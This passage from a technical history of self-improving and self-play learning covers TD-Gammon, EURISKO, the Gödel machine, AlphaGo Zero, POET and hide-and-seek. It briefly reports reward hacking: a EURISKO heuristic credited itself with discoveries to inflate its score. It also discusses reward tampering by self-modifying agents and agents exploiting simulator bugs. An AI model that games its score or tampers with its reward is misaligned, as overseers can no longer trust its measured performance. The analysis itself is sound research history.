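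Sutton also tested the method on a random walk. Each walk starts in the middle of a row of five positions and steps left or right at random until it leaves the row. The learner has to predict the chance of leaving on the right. Sutton used 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the methods went through each set repeatedly until their predictions settled, learning from final outcomes gave the largest errors. It fits the outcomes in the training data more closely than any other method, but with only ten walks in a set, it also fitted a lot of chance variation.

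Under the simple rule, information about the outcome reaches earlier states slowly, because each correction goes back only one state. Sutton's more general version, TD(λ), also corrects earlier predictions, with the correction multiplied by λ for each step back. Setting λ to 0 gives the simple rule, and setting it to 1 gives the same total correction as learning from the final outcome. When the learner saw each set of walks only once, a λ of about 0.3 worked best.

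A checkers program can choose moves using only a value function for states, because the rules specify where each move leads. An agent that does not know what its actions will do cannot choose this way. Christopher Watkins addressed this problem in his thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). In *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins recalls reading a paper by Andrew Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson on learning to balance a pole, and wanting a theory that explained why its algorithm worked. He found one in a 1962 book on dynamic programming, a method for computing the best policy in a world whose rules are fully known. He then asked whether an agent in such a world could learn that policy without knowing the rules.

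His answer, Q-learning, stores a value for each pair of state and action. After taking action *a* in state *x*, receiving reward *r* and arriving in state *y*, the agent updates

$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(x,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(y,b)\,]$$

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum runs over the actions *b* available in *y*. The rule assumes that the agent will act as well as it can from *y* on, even if its next move is an experiment. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that the values converge to those of the best policy if the agent keeps them in a table, tries every action in every state without end, and reduces the learning rate at a suitable pace. The rule does not specify how to explore, and Watkins therefore calls reinforcement learning only half an algorithm.

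### TD-Gammon

Backgammon, a dice game in which two players move checkers around a board in opposite directions, has an estimated 10²⁰ or more positions, so no agent could try every action in every one. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, used a neural network instead of a table so that what the network learned about one position would carry over to similar ones.

In the first experiments the network's input was only the number of each side's checkers at each location. It had four outputs, which estimated the chances that either side would win normally or win a "gammon", which counts double. After every move, training changed the weights *w* by

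$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

where Y is the network's estimate and the gradient ∇ shows how each weight affects it. This is TD(λ) for a network: if the estimate rises from one position to the next, the update also raises the estimates for earlier positions, by less the further back they lie.

The network chose the moves for both sides, scoring every legal move after each roll and taking the one with the best expected outcome for the side to move. It started with random weights, so early games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 when people play. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit the opponent's checkers and avoid leaving its own lone checkers exposed. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units (the nodes between input and output) reached a strong intermediate level, about the same as Neurogammon,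 an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games and given hand-designed features.

The versions that played champions were not free of human knowledge. Tesauro added Neurogammon's features to the input, and from version 2.0 the program also looked one step further ahead. A blog post, *The Neural Network That Mastered Backgammon*, gives 1.5 million training games for version 2.1. The results against leading players were:

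| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result in points | Per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Several top players, including former champions | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Forty games are too few to distinguish a small difference in skill from luck with the dice. But Robertie, a former world champion, also studied the program's moves, and judged that version 2.1 and the best humans differed by only a few hundredths of a point per game. Kit Woolsey, another top player, thought it evaluated positions far better than he did, though he saw technical weaknesses.

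TD-Gammon also changed how experts open the game. For about thirty years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which puts a lone checker on a valuable point and risks a hit. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two checkers at the far end of the board higher. In 1992 Robertie published the program's rollouts, in which it played out each option thousands of times with different dice, and they favoured splitting. The program was in a sense checking its own ratings, since it played both sides of those games. Then a few top players tried the split in tournaments and did well, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared.

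### Was it the learner or the game?

Tesauro thought that backgammon itself had helped. The dice lead self-play into a wide variety of positions, whereas in a game without chance a program may explore only a narrow range and learn a terrible strategy that happens to work when it plays itself. The checkers mostly move forward, so even random play eventually produces a winner and therefore a reward. He also found that the network first learned simple rules, such as "exposed checkers are bad", that a weighted sum of the inputs can express. These rules were enough to beat typical human beginners.

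Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, went further and removed temporal-difference learning altogether. They took a similar network with 3,980 weights, all starting at zero, and trained it with a minimal version of the evolutionary loop:

1. Add random noise to the champion's weights to make a challenger.
2. Let the two play a few games.
3. If the challenger wins clearly enough, change the champion.

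At first, a winning challenger replaced the champion, and progress stalled because weaker players kept beating better ones by luck. Pollack and Blair then had the champion and challenger play pairs of games with the same dice and the order of play reversed, and moved the champion's weights only 5% of the way toward a successful challenger's. They also required more convincing wins as training went on. After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Their best networks won about 45%.

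However, nine of ten repeat runs failed, apparently because the standard for winning rose too early. When Pollack and Blair made the standard depend on the challengers' success rate, all ten runs produced competitive players.

They concluded that temporal-difference learning had helped TD-Gammon but was not essential, and that its success came mostly from the game itself and from self-play. To test the role of self-play, they compared champions and challengers by their results against a fixed opponent instead of against each other. Against a weak opponent, learning was fast at first, then slowed as wins became routine. Against a strong one, it was very slow at first because wins were rare. Using the current champion as the opponent worked better than any of the fixed opponents, because it kept the chance of winning near 50%. Self-play thus provided a curriculum, much as the evolving tests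 had in Hillis's experiment.

They based their argument about the game on how often fortunes reverse. While the two sides can still hit each other, the chance of winning typically stays between about 15% and 85%, so nearly every move can still affect the result and the learner can learn from it. They also expected the dice to make collusion difficult, whereas in chess two copies of a learner might settle into easy draws and stop improving.

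Tesauro replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998), where he tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval over 10,000 games. The one with nearly the same architecture as Pollack and Blair's won 56%. He put the gap at 400 to 550 rating points, about the distance between an average human player and a world-class one. He suspected that hill-climbing had learned only a weighted sum of the inputs, which is what Pubeval uses. When he repeated their experiment, his best network won 41%, and its weights had stayed so small that it could compute little more than such a sum.

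Tesauro's reply undermines the claim that the two methods reached similar skill, and it shows that the learning rule strongly affected how well a network learned to play. Even so, the cruder method did make progress. Pollack and Blair's finding that the opponent mattered when the learning rule stayed the same is compatible with Tesauro's finding that the rule mattered when the game and network stayed nearly the same. Neither experiment changed the game, so the idea that reversals make backgammon easy to learn remained a conjecture. Pollack and Blair's advice to test any successful setup with the weakest possible learner is still good, because otherwise the learner may get credit for what its environment contributed.

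### One game, one score, one learning rule

TD-Gammon probably meets the three criteria of Gao and colleagues, since it generated its own experience and kept what it learned. But it could only improve at backgammon, and even its use of the doubling cube, which players use to raise the stakes, came from a formula that Tesauro added after training. Its success was hard to transfer to other games. Tesauro expected chess and Go to need an artificial source of randomness and perhaps a different description of the board, and no program mastered Go through self-play alone until AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

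Games also provide an evaluator, because the rules determine who has won, and a computer can play as many games as time allows. By contrast, Tesauro noted that a program learning to trade on financial markets might have only a fixed amount of historical data. Outside games, someone usually also has to decide what counts as success, much as Samuel did when he fixed the sign of piece advantage.

Alpha also could not change its own learning rule. It could adjust its weights and swap features, but the features came from a list that Samuel had written, and he knew of no satisfactory way for the program to generate its own. When its learning became unstable, Samuel diagnosed the faults and rewrote the procedure himself.

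## Programs that change how they learn, 1965 to 2007

In the decades after Samuel's checkers program, a few researchers tried to write programs that could improve their own learning procedures. The best-known argument for expecting a lot from this is in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than any person could. He inferred that it could also design machines better than itself. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). The first such machine would be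 the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the definition and the premise alone. They imply that the machine is a better designer than the people who built it, so its first redesign will probably be an improvement, if a better design exists and the machine has the means to build and test it. An explosion also requires that the improvements continue and don't shrink too fast. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The improvements never stop, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. If each redesign instead adds 10% of the current ability, growth is exponential. Good's premise gives no reason to expect the second case rather than the first, and the relevant experiments are recent.

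Good also did not describe a program that could start the process. He thought designers would first have to understand the human brain or human thought better.

### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, did write programs of this kind. His first, AM, explored elementary mathematics in the 1970s using heuristics, or rules of thumb. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) describes how some heuristics directed AM to promising topics, experiments and definitions, while others rated the results for usefulness and "interestingness". AM added the new concepts to its vocabulary so that it could build on them. However, it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the new fields it reached, and Lenat and Brown thought this was what ultimately limited it.

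EURISKO, the successor, represented each heuristic as an object that it could inspect and edit, just like a mathematical concept. One heuristic could therefore take another as input. For example, a rule might advise trying a more specialised version of anything that usually fails but occasionally works very well. Such a rule could apply to a mathematical operation, another heuristic, or itself. In Han and colleagues' terms, EURISKO's heuristics belonged to both the learner and the improver.

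EURISKO became known for playing the science-fiction game Traveller, in which players design fleets of warships within a budget. There are far too many possible fleets to try them all, and most make no sense. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, the program easily won the 1981 tournament and became the top-ranked player in the United States. Almost all the other finalists brought about 20 agile, thinly armoured ships, each with one huge weapon. EURISKO's very different fleet destroyed such opponents while losing about a third of its main ships. The organisers changed the rules to discourage extreme designs, but EURISKO won a second national tournament.

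Lenat had helped EURISKO find the principles behind its fleets. A contributor to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, an online discussion, reports that Lenat credited himself with 60% of the solution and EURISKO with 40%, and suspects that even 40% overstates the program's share.

Jürgen Schmidhuber objected in 1987 that EURISKO relied on its user as the evaluator. Ren and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, summarise his argument that a person interpreted the output and removed unproductive heuristics because the program could not reliably tell which ones deserved credit. This criticism applies more to the heuristics than to the fleets, since the rules of Traveller determine who wins a battle.

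Lenat reported a fault that supports the objection. EURISKO gave each heuristic a numerical worth, but heuristics could edit the records that determined it. One new heuristic soon reached nearly the highest value possible. It took a person, Lenat, to notice that this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. Researchers now call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the designers wanted it to measure.

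It is also unclear how much of EURISKO's tournament success came from its edited heuristics, as opposed to its original ones and Lenat's own choices. AM had a similar problem. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called it a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed.

### Evolving the learning procedure

Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), drew on EURISKO, neural networks and genetic algorithms. He argued that a learner should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies it uses to solve it. Improving those strategies also requires strategies, which the learner should improve in turn, and so on.

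One of Schmidhuber's methods was "Meta-Evolution", which he describes in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn* (2020) as genetic programming applied to itself. It evolves the rules for breeding programs, such as those for crossover and mutation, along with the programs, and favours rules that produce better programs. A further level evolves the rules for breeding those rules, and there can be more levels above that.

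The computation needed rises steeply with each level. If judging one breeding rule takes a run of 10,000 programs, and judging one rule at the next level up takes a run of 10,000 breeding rules, then judging that higher-level rule takes 100 million programs. However many levels are added, the rules at the top level stay fixed.

The thesis therefore also proposed learning mechanisms that could work on themselves, so that no separate levels were needed. Schmidhuber built a simple language that could refer to and extend itself, and put it under pressure to organise itself. He conceded that the results showed no concrete example of self-reference, and that the computers of the time were clearly too weak to make one likely.

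### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, turned the idea of a single level into a working system. Its policy is a table of probabilities for choosing the next instruction in a simple programming language. Most instructions do ordinary things such as adding two numbers, but a few change the table. The system chooses these like any other instruction, so a change to the table can also affect how often it makes later changes and which ones.

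At first the instructions are almost random, so most changes to the policy will be useless or harmful. The success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, set out in full, removes those that reward does not justify:

1. Before a change, the system saves the old probabilities. It also keeps a record of the time and the total reward so far at each checkpoint.
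2. At the next checkpoint, it computes the average reward per time step since the most recent surviving change, and compares this with the average since the surviving change before that, or since the start if there is none.
3. If the more recent average is not higher, the system restores the old probabilities and repeats the comparison for the next most recent change.

Let R(t) be the total reward up to time *t*, and let t₁ to t_V be the times of the surviving changes, from oldest to newest. After each checkpoint,

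$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V}$$

Each surviving change thus marks the start of a period in which reward has come faster than over any longer period in the chain.

Suppose a system makes change A at step 100, when it has earned 10 points, and change B at step 200, when it has 30. At step 300 it has 42 points and runs a check:

| Measured from | Points since then | Steps since then | Points per step |
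|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42 | 300 | 0.14 |
| Change A | 32 | 200 | 0.16 |
| Change B | 12 | 100 | 0.12 |

Reward has come more slowly since B than since A, so the system undoes B. It keeps A because the average reward per step has been higher since A (0.16) than since the start (0.14). But if the next 200 steps bring only 8 points, both averages will fall to 0.10, and the system will undo A too.

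The clock never stops or resets in this scheme, so time spent on learning also counts against the system. An elaborate learning method has to produce enough extra reward to make up for the time its computation takes. The system has some control over when the next check takes place, so it can allow time for a change to increase reward.

The main weakness is that each change gets only one trial. In the example, B might have been a good change that happened to coincide with harder tasks. Schmidhuber and colleagues deliberately credit each change with all later reward, since an early change may have made later ones possible. A useless change can therefore survive because a good one followed it, a little like EURISKO's credit-taking heuristic. But a change cannot falsify the records, because the reward comes from the environment and the program cannot modify the rule that undoes changes.

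Schmidhuber and colleagues first tested the success-story algorithm as a safeguard for a different learner, which searched for short programs to guide an agent through a maze. Whenever a program reached a goal, the learner made that program's instructions more probable in later searches. Over 40 rounds with a growing set of goals, the learner took 1.82 million steps in total on its own and 873,000 with the algorithm. The learner had become so biased toward its solution for the fifth goal that it was slow to find the sixth, and the algorithm undid some of that bias. At the end, 63 changes remained in force with the algorithm, compared with 996 without it. These figures are for the best learning rate in each case. The algorithm also let the learner work at high learning rates where it otherwise failed on many goals.

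In a second experiment, a system with the self-modifying policy had to compute a series of functions that began with x + y and ended with (x + y − z)⁸. It learned the last function after about 100 million trials, whereas random search would have needed about 10¹⁷. It made roughly 500,000 self-modifications, of which about 200 remained at the end. The system also altered how often it modified itself, with changes to the policy becoming much more frequent early on and rarer once there was little left to learn.

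This doesn't show that the system got better at learning. Random search had to find the hardest function directly, while the system worked up to it through easier ones in an order the researchers chose, so some of the gain probably came from this curriculum. The experiment had no control system that went through the same tasks with a fixed learning strategy. Schmidhuber and colleagues found it hard to determine how much the system had used self-modification to learn how to modify itself. In Han and colleagues' grading, the experiment is evidence for L2, a revised improvement process, but not for L3, a better one.

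### The Gödel machine

The success-story algorithm can undo a bad change only after the system has run with it for a while. In *Gödel Machines* (2003, published as a book chapter in 2007), Schmidhuber proposed a machine that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how formal statements can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two programs. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, and the other searches for proofs. The designer also supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial software, what is known about the environment, and the utility function. A typical utility function is the expected total reward from now to the end of the machine's life:

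$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\,\Big|\,s, Env\Big]$$

where *s* is the state of the machine, Env the state of the environment, μ the probabilities that govern the environment, and *r* the reward at each time up to the last, T.

While the solver works, the proof searcher generates candidate programs for rewriting the machine, along with proofs about them. It looks for a proof of the following statement, in which a switch bit of 1 means running the candidate at time t₁ and 0 means carrying on as before:

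$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{bit}=1),\, Env(t_1)] > u[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{bit}=0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

When it finds one in time to act on it, the machine runs the candidate. The candidate may rewrite any part of the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms. It may also replace the utility function, but only if the machine has proved that the replacement is better under the old one.

Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal". This follows almost directly from the statement above. If the machine carries on as before, it might find a better rewrite later. The value of carrying on includes that possibility, so a proof that switching is better also proves that waiting for an alternative is not worthwhile. The proof must also account for how the rewrite will affect all later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need a separate level to check whether it is becoming better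 at improving itself.

"Globally optimal" here means only that switching now is better than continuing the current search. The theorem does not establish that the new program is the best one possible, or that the machine will ever find a rewrite. It also depends on the axioms, which Schmidhuber assumes are consistent but which could still be false. If the coding agent from the date example had an axiom that all customers write the day first, it might prove that it should delete its check for other formats, and then do worse. The protection of the utility function is also limited, because when utility is the sum of reward signals, a machine that can tamper with the signals may be able to prove that it should. Ren and colleagues cite 2011 work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring that identified reward tampering and self-deception as risks for self-modifying agents.

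Some useful proofs should be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. If the machine will run for a long time, the rewrite will clearly save more time than the switch takes, so the proof does not have to calculate either utility exactly.

Most improvements to an agent are harder to prove worthwhile. Before adding the failing input to its test reports, for example, the coding agent would have to prove that this raises its expected reward over all future jobs. Whether it does depends on what customers will ask for and how a language model will respond to the longer reports. Nobody has axioms that describe either well enough for such a proof. A stronger theorem prover would not help, because it would still need those axioms to start from.

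Even when a proof exists, the search can be very slow. The initial searcher runs many proof-generating programs and gives each a share of the time equal to its prior probability. Schmidhuber shows that this takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest of those programs would take alone, but the constant is one divided by that program's probability. For a program of 20 instructions, each chosen from ten equally likely options, the constant is 10²⁰. At a billion steps per second, the search could take about 3,000 years to give that program a single step. The machine may eventually prove that it should adopt a faster searcher, but it has to find the first such proof with the initial searcher.

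The machine will also miss some improvements however long it searches. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine cannot adopt a rewrite if the claim that it helps is one of those statements. Schmidhuber answers that people are no better off, since they cannot prove these things either, but people do not usually wait for a proof. Engineers try a change, measure the result and undo the change if it does harm, as the success-story algorithm does. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, two much later systems built on language models, also rely on tests instead of proofs.

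## Deep learning, self-play and generated environments, 2015 to 2021

Programs that rewrote their own learning rules stayed small and experimental. From about 2015, researchers got much further by combining simpler, older methods with far more computation and with deep neural networks, which have many layers of units between input and output. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI company in London, published the deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari video games. It used Watkins's Q-learning, but replaced his table of values with a deep network that took the pixels on a screen as input. Results varied a lot between games. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) lists an average of 304 points for such a network in Breakout, where rewards come quickly, but only 50 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the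 first reward requires a long series of correct moves.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's first programs for the board game Go learned from the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. One of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and learned without any human games.

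AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs. For any position, it gives a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The program does not simply play the most probable move. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations:

1. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest sum Q + U until it reaches a position that is new to it. Q is the average value of the positions it has already found beyond that move. U is a bonus that is larger for moves the network considers probable and shrinks as the search tries a move more often.
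2. The network evaluates the new position, and the search adds it to the tree.
3. The search updates Q for every move that led there.
4. After 1,600 repetitions, the program chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one.

These frequencies, π, usually favour much stronger moves than *p* does, so the program can use them as lessons for the network. When the game ends, it also knows the winner *z*, which is 1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

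$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. The third slightly penalises large weights to limit overfitting.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search finds that the second is better and tries the moves 400, 1,100 and 100 times, or 25%, 69% and 6% of the total. The second term is then about 1.10. It would fall to its minimum of 0.78 if the network's probabilities matched the search's percentages. If the network also estimated *v* at 0.2 and the player went on to lose, the first term would be (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. After many such corrections, the network's move probabilities and position estimates improve. This makes later searches stronger, and their results give the network better targets to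 train on. Samuel's checkers program had also corrected its evaluations by looking ahead, but it did not learn which moves to consider.

A new version of the network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far before it could generate training games. Pollack and Blair had needed a similar safeguard in backgammon, where weaker players kept replacing better ones by luck.

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, took about 40 days and 29 million games and produced a program that beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master used the same kind of network and search but had started from human games and hand-designed features, and it had won all 60 online games against top professionals.

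Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first day of training. After 40 days, the final program was rated 5,185 with search and its network alone was rated 3,055, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network could therefore still learn a lot from the search.

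This loop was reliable mainly because the program had the exact rules of Go. The rules determine which position follows each move, so during the search the program could misjudge a position but never consider an impossible one. They also give every finished game a definite winner, which corrects the network's estimates even when they start out random. Human scoring is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory, so Silver and colleagues trained with a formal scoring rule that a program can always apply. If the simulated rules had been slightly wrong, the search would probably have found moves that exploited the error, and training would have copied those moves into the network.

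Tesauro had expected Go to need an artificial source of randomness in place of backgammon's dice, and AlphaGo Zero used two. In training games it chose each of the first 30 moves at random, favoring moves in proportion to how often the search had tried them, and it added noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search. Within months, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) described AlphaZero, a more general version that learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, as well as Go. In both programs people had designed the search, the loss and the learning rule, and training did not change them.

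### Evolving a network's weights

Evolution strategies also benefited from more computation. Salimans and colleagues, at the AI company OpenAI, used them to train networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. At each step, they made many copies of the network, added different random noise to each copy's weights, and ran each copy for an episode, meaning one complete attempt at the task. They then updated the weights by

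$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where εᵢ is the random noise for copy *i*, σ is the size of the noise, Fᵢ is the total reward that the copy earned, *n* is the number of copies and α is the learning rate. Everything after α is an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest.

For example, suppose a network has a single weight of 1 and σ is 0.1. One copy gets noise of +1, so its weight becomes 1.1, and it earns 12 points. Another gets noise of −1, so its weight becomes 0.9, and it earns 8. The estimate is (12 − 8) / (2 × 0.1) = 20, so with a learning rate of 0.001 the network's weight rises to 1.02. Every copy affects the next network, whereas in the early Berlin experiments a candidate either replaced its parent or was discarded. Salimans and colleagues kept σ fixed because they found no benefit in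 adapting it.

Policy-gradient methods, the usual alternative, add randomness to the agent's actions instead of its weights and make the actions that preceded high reward more likely. In a long episode, it is hard to tell which actions led to the reward, and the noise in the gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. Evolution strategies avoid this problem by crediting a whole set of weights with the whole episode's reward, but they ignore when the reward came, which could be useful information.

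Their practical advantage is that many processors can share the work easily. If every processor has the random seeds from which the others generate their noise, each has to send only its reward, a single number, for all of them to compute the same update. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores, and in ten minutes on 1,440 cores.

On 51 Atari games, evolution strategies scored higher than A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method, on 23 and lower on 28. Evolution strategies used about the same amount of computation as A3C but roughly three times as much game experience, one billion frames compared with 320 million. Each method did far better than the other on some games. Evolution strategies scored 11,200 in Kangaroo, compared with A3C's 106, but 9.5 in Breakout, compared with 552. On simulated robots, they needed up to about eight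 times as much experience as a policy-gradient method on the harder walking and hopping tasks, and less on some of the easier ones. They were also unreliable until Salimans and colleagues changed the networks so that small changes in the weights produced more varied behaviour.

These results show that a method can compete without working out which actions were good, provided that it can easily gather a lot of experience. A simulator can run many copies of a task in parallel, but a physical robot could not practise on 1,440 bodies at once.

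### AutoML-Zero: evolving the learning algorithm

AlphaGo Zero and evolution strategies improved a network's weights with a learning algorithm that people had written. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved the learning algorithm itself. Each candidate is a program with three parts. Setup prepares the memory, Predict computes an answer from an example's input, and Learn can change the memory after receiving the correct answer. To score a candidate, the system runs Setup once, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, then runs only Predict on new examples and measures its error.

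Programs can use 65 basic operations, such as multiplying a number by a vector or taking a sine. Real and colleagues allowed only operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, and they left out derivatives and all machine learning concepts. Evolution starts with a population of empty programs. In each cycle, the system removes the oldest program, picks others at random (typically ten), and copies the best of them. It then usually mutates the copy by adding or removing an instruction, changing one of an instruction's arguments, or replacing all the instructions in one part.

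Even for a trivial task, good programs in this space can be as rare as one in 10¹². A processor core could test up to 10,000 programs per second, so one core searching at random would need about three years to find such a program, and harder tasks would take far longer. Real and colleagues used small versions of the tasks, recognised programs equivalent to ones they had already tested, and ran evolution on hundreds of cores for five days.

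Evolution rediscovered two-layer neural networks and backpropagation, the standard method for computing how each weight affects the error. In that experiment, other neural networks had labelled the training data, which favours neural networks as the answer. Real and colleagues then evolved programs to classify small photographs. These programs beat a simple hand-designed two-layer network, and some contained techniques that researchers already used, such as averaging the weights from different stages of training. The gains carried over to other image collections. When evolution started from an existing algorithm instead, it adapted the algorithm to the task. With little training data, for example, it added noise in a way that resembles dropout, a common defence against overfitting.

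Schmidhuber had proposed evolving learning procedures in 1987, and Real and colleagues succeeded at part of that idea. They dropped his requirement that the system also apply to itself. The evolved programs learned to classify images but did not affect how evolution produced the next programs. In Han and colleagues' terms, the improver was the researchers' evolutionary procedure, which stayed fixed.

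### POET: obstacle courses that evolve

AutoML-Zero searched for better learners on tasks that people had chosen. Other researchers tried to generate the tasks too, as Hillis had done with his evolving test lists. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) evolved whole obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. The walker earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

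POET maintains a population of pairs, each consisting of a course and a neural network that controls the walker on it. The first pair is flat ground and a network with random weights. The system then repeats four operations, some more often than others:

1. **Mutation.** If a network scores at least 200 on its course, the course may produce variants. Each variant changes some of the settings for gaps, stumps, stairs and roughness by a small step.
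2. **Filtering.** POET tests a network on each new course and discards the course if the score is below 50, which suggests that it is too hard, or above 300, which suggests that it is too easy. It gives priority to courses unlike those it already has. The main experiments allowed 20 active courses, and the oldest made way for new ones.
3. **Training.** Each network trains on its own course, using the evolution strategies of Salimans and colleagues.
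4. **Transfer.** At intervals, POET tries the networks from other courses on each course and replaces the resident network if one of them does better.

Transfer helped in ways that would be hard to plan. On the first, flat course, the walker learned to move forward in a kneeling position. POET copied the network to a variant with small stumps, where the walker kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred the standing walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after further training. The kneeling walker reached 309 with the same amount of computation. About half of all attempts to replace a network through transfer succeeded.

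Wang and colleagues compared POET with direct training, in which a new network trained only on one of the difficult courses. The best scores from direct training on three such courses were between 13.6 and 39.6, far below the 230 that counts as success. The walkers typically went as far as the first serious obstacle and then stood still, because this avoided the penalty for falling.

A second comparison used a curriculum that started on flat ground and moved step by step toward a chosen course. Agents trained this way often solved courses in the easiest of three groups, but they could not match POET on the two harder groups. Without transfer, POET never produced and solved a course in the hardest group.

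The comparison without transfer is the most convincing of the three, because it changes only one part of the system. The other two favour POET somewhat. Wang and colleagues chose the target courses from those that POET had already solved, so they did not test how often POET would reach a target that someone else had set. They also gave the curriculum only as much training as POET had used along the line of courses leading to the target. This is a reasonable way to measure the path's efficiency, but finding the path also required training all the other pairs, and a full run took about ten days on 256 cores. POET seems to be a good way to find hard but solvable problems, though there is less evidence that it is a good way to solve a particular one.

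### Hide-and-seek: opponents as the curriculum

Learners can also create new challenges for each other without anyone mutating the environment. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received a reward of 1 at each step if no seeker could see any of them, and −1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they got no reward for doing so.

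Six strategies appeared in succession:

| Episodes so far (approximate) | Side | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to jump into the shelter |
| 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter |
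| Later | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building |

Each new strategy made the other side's current one less effective, so the agents always had something to learn. The researchers had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps. Box surfing was possible only because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. This ingenious use of the rules is of no value to a physical robot. In other cases, hiders ran away from the play area, using boxes as shields.

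To test whether the agents had learned anything more general, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five other tasks in the same simulated world, with the same kinds of objects and actions. On three tasks, including returning to a starting point after locking a box, they did slightly better than agents that started from scratch or agents trained to explore. They did slightly worse than the agents trained to explore at keeping count of hidden boxes. On the fifth task, building a shelter around an object, they learned a little more slowly than agents that started from scratch.

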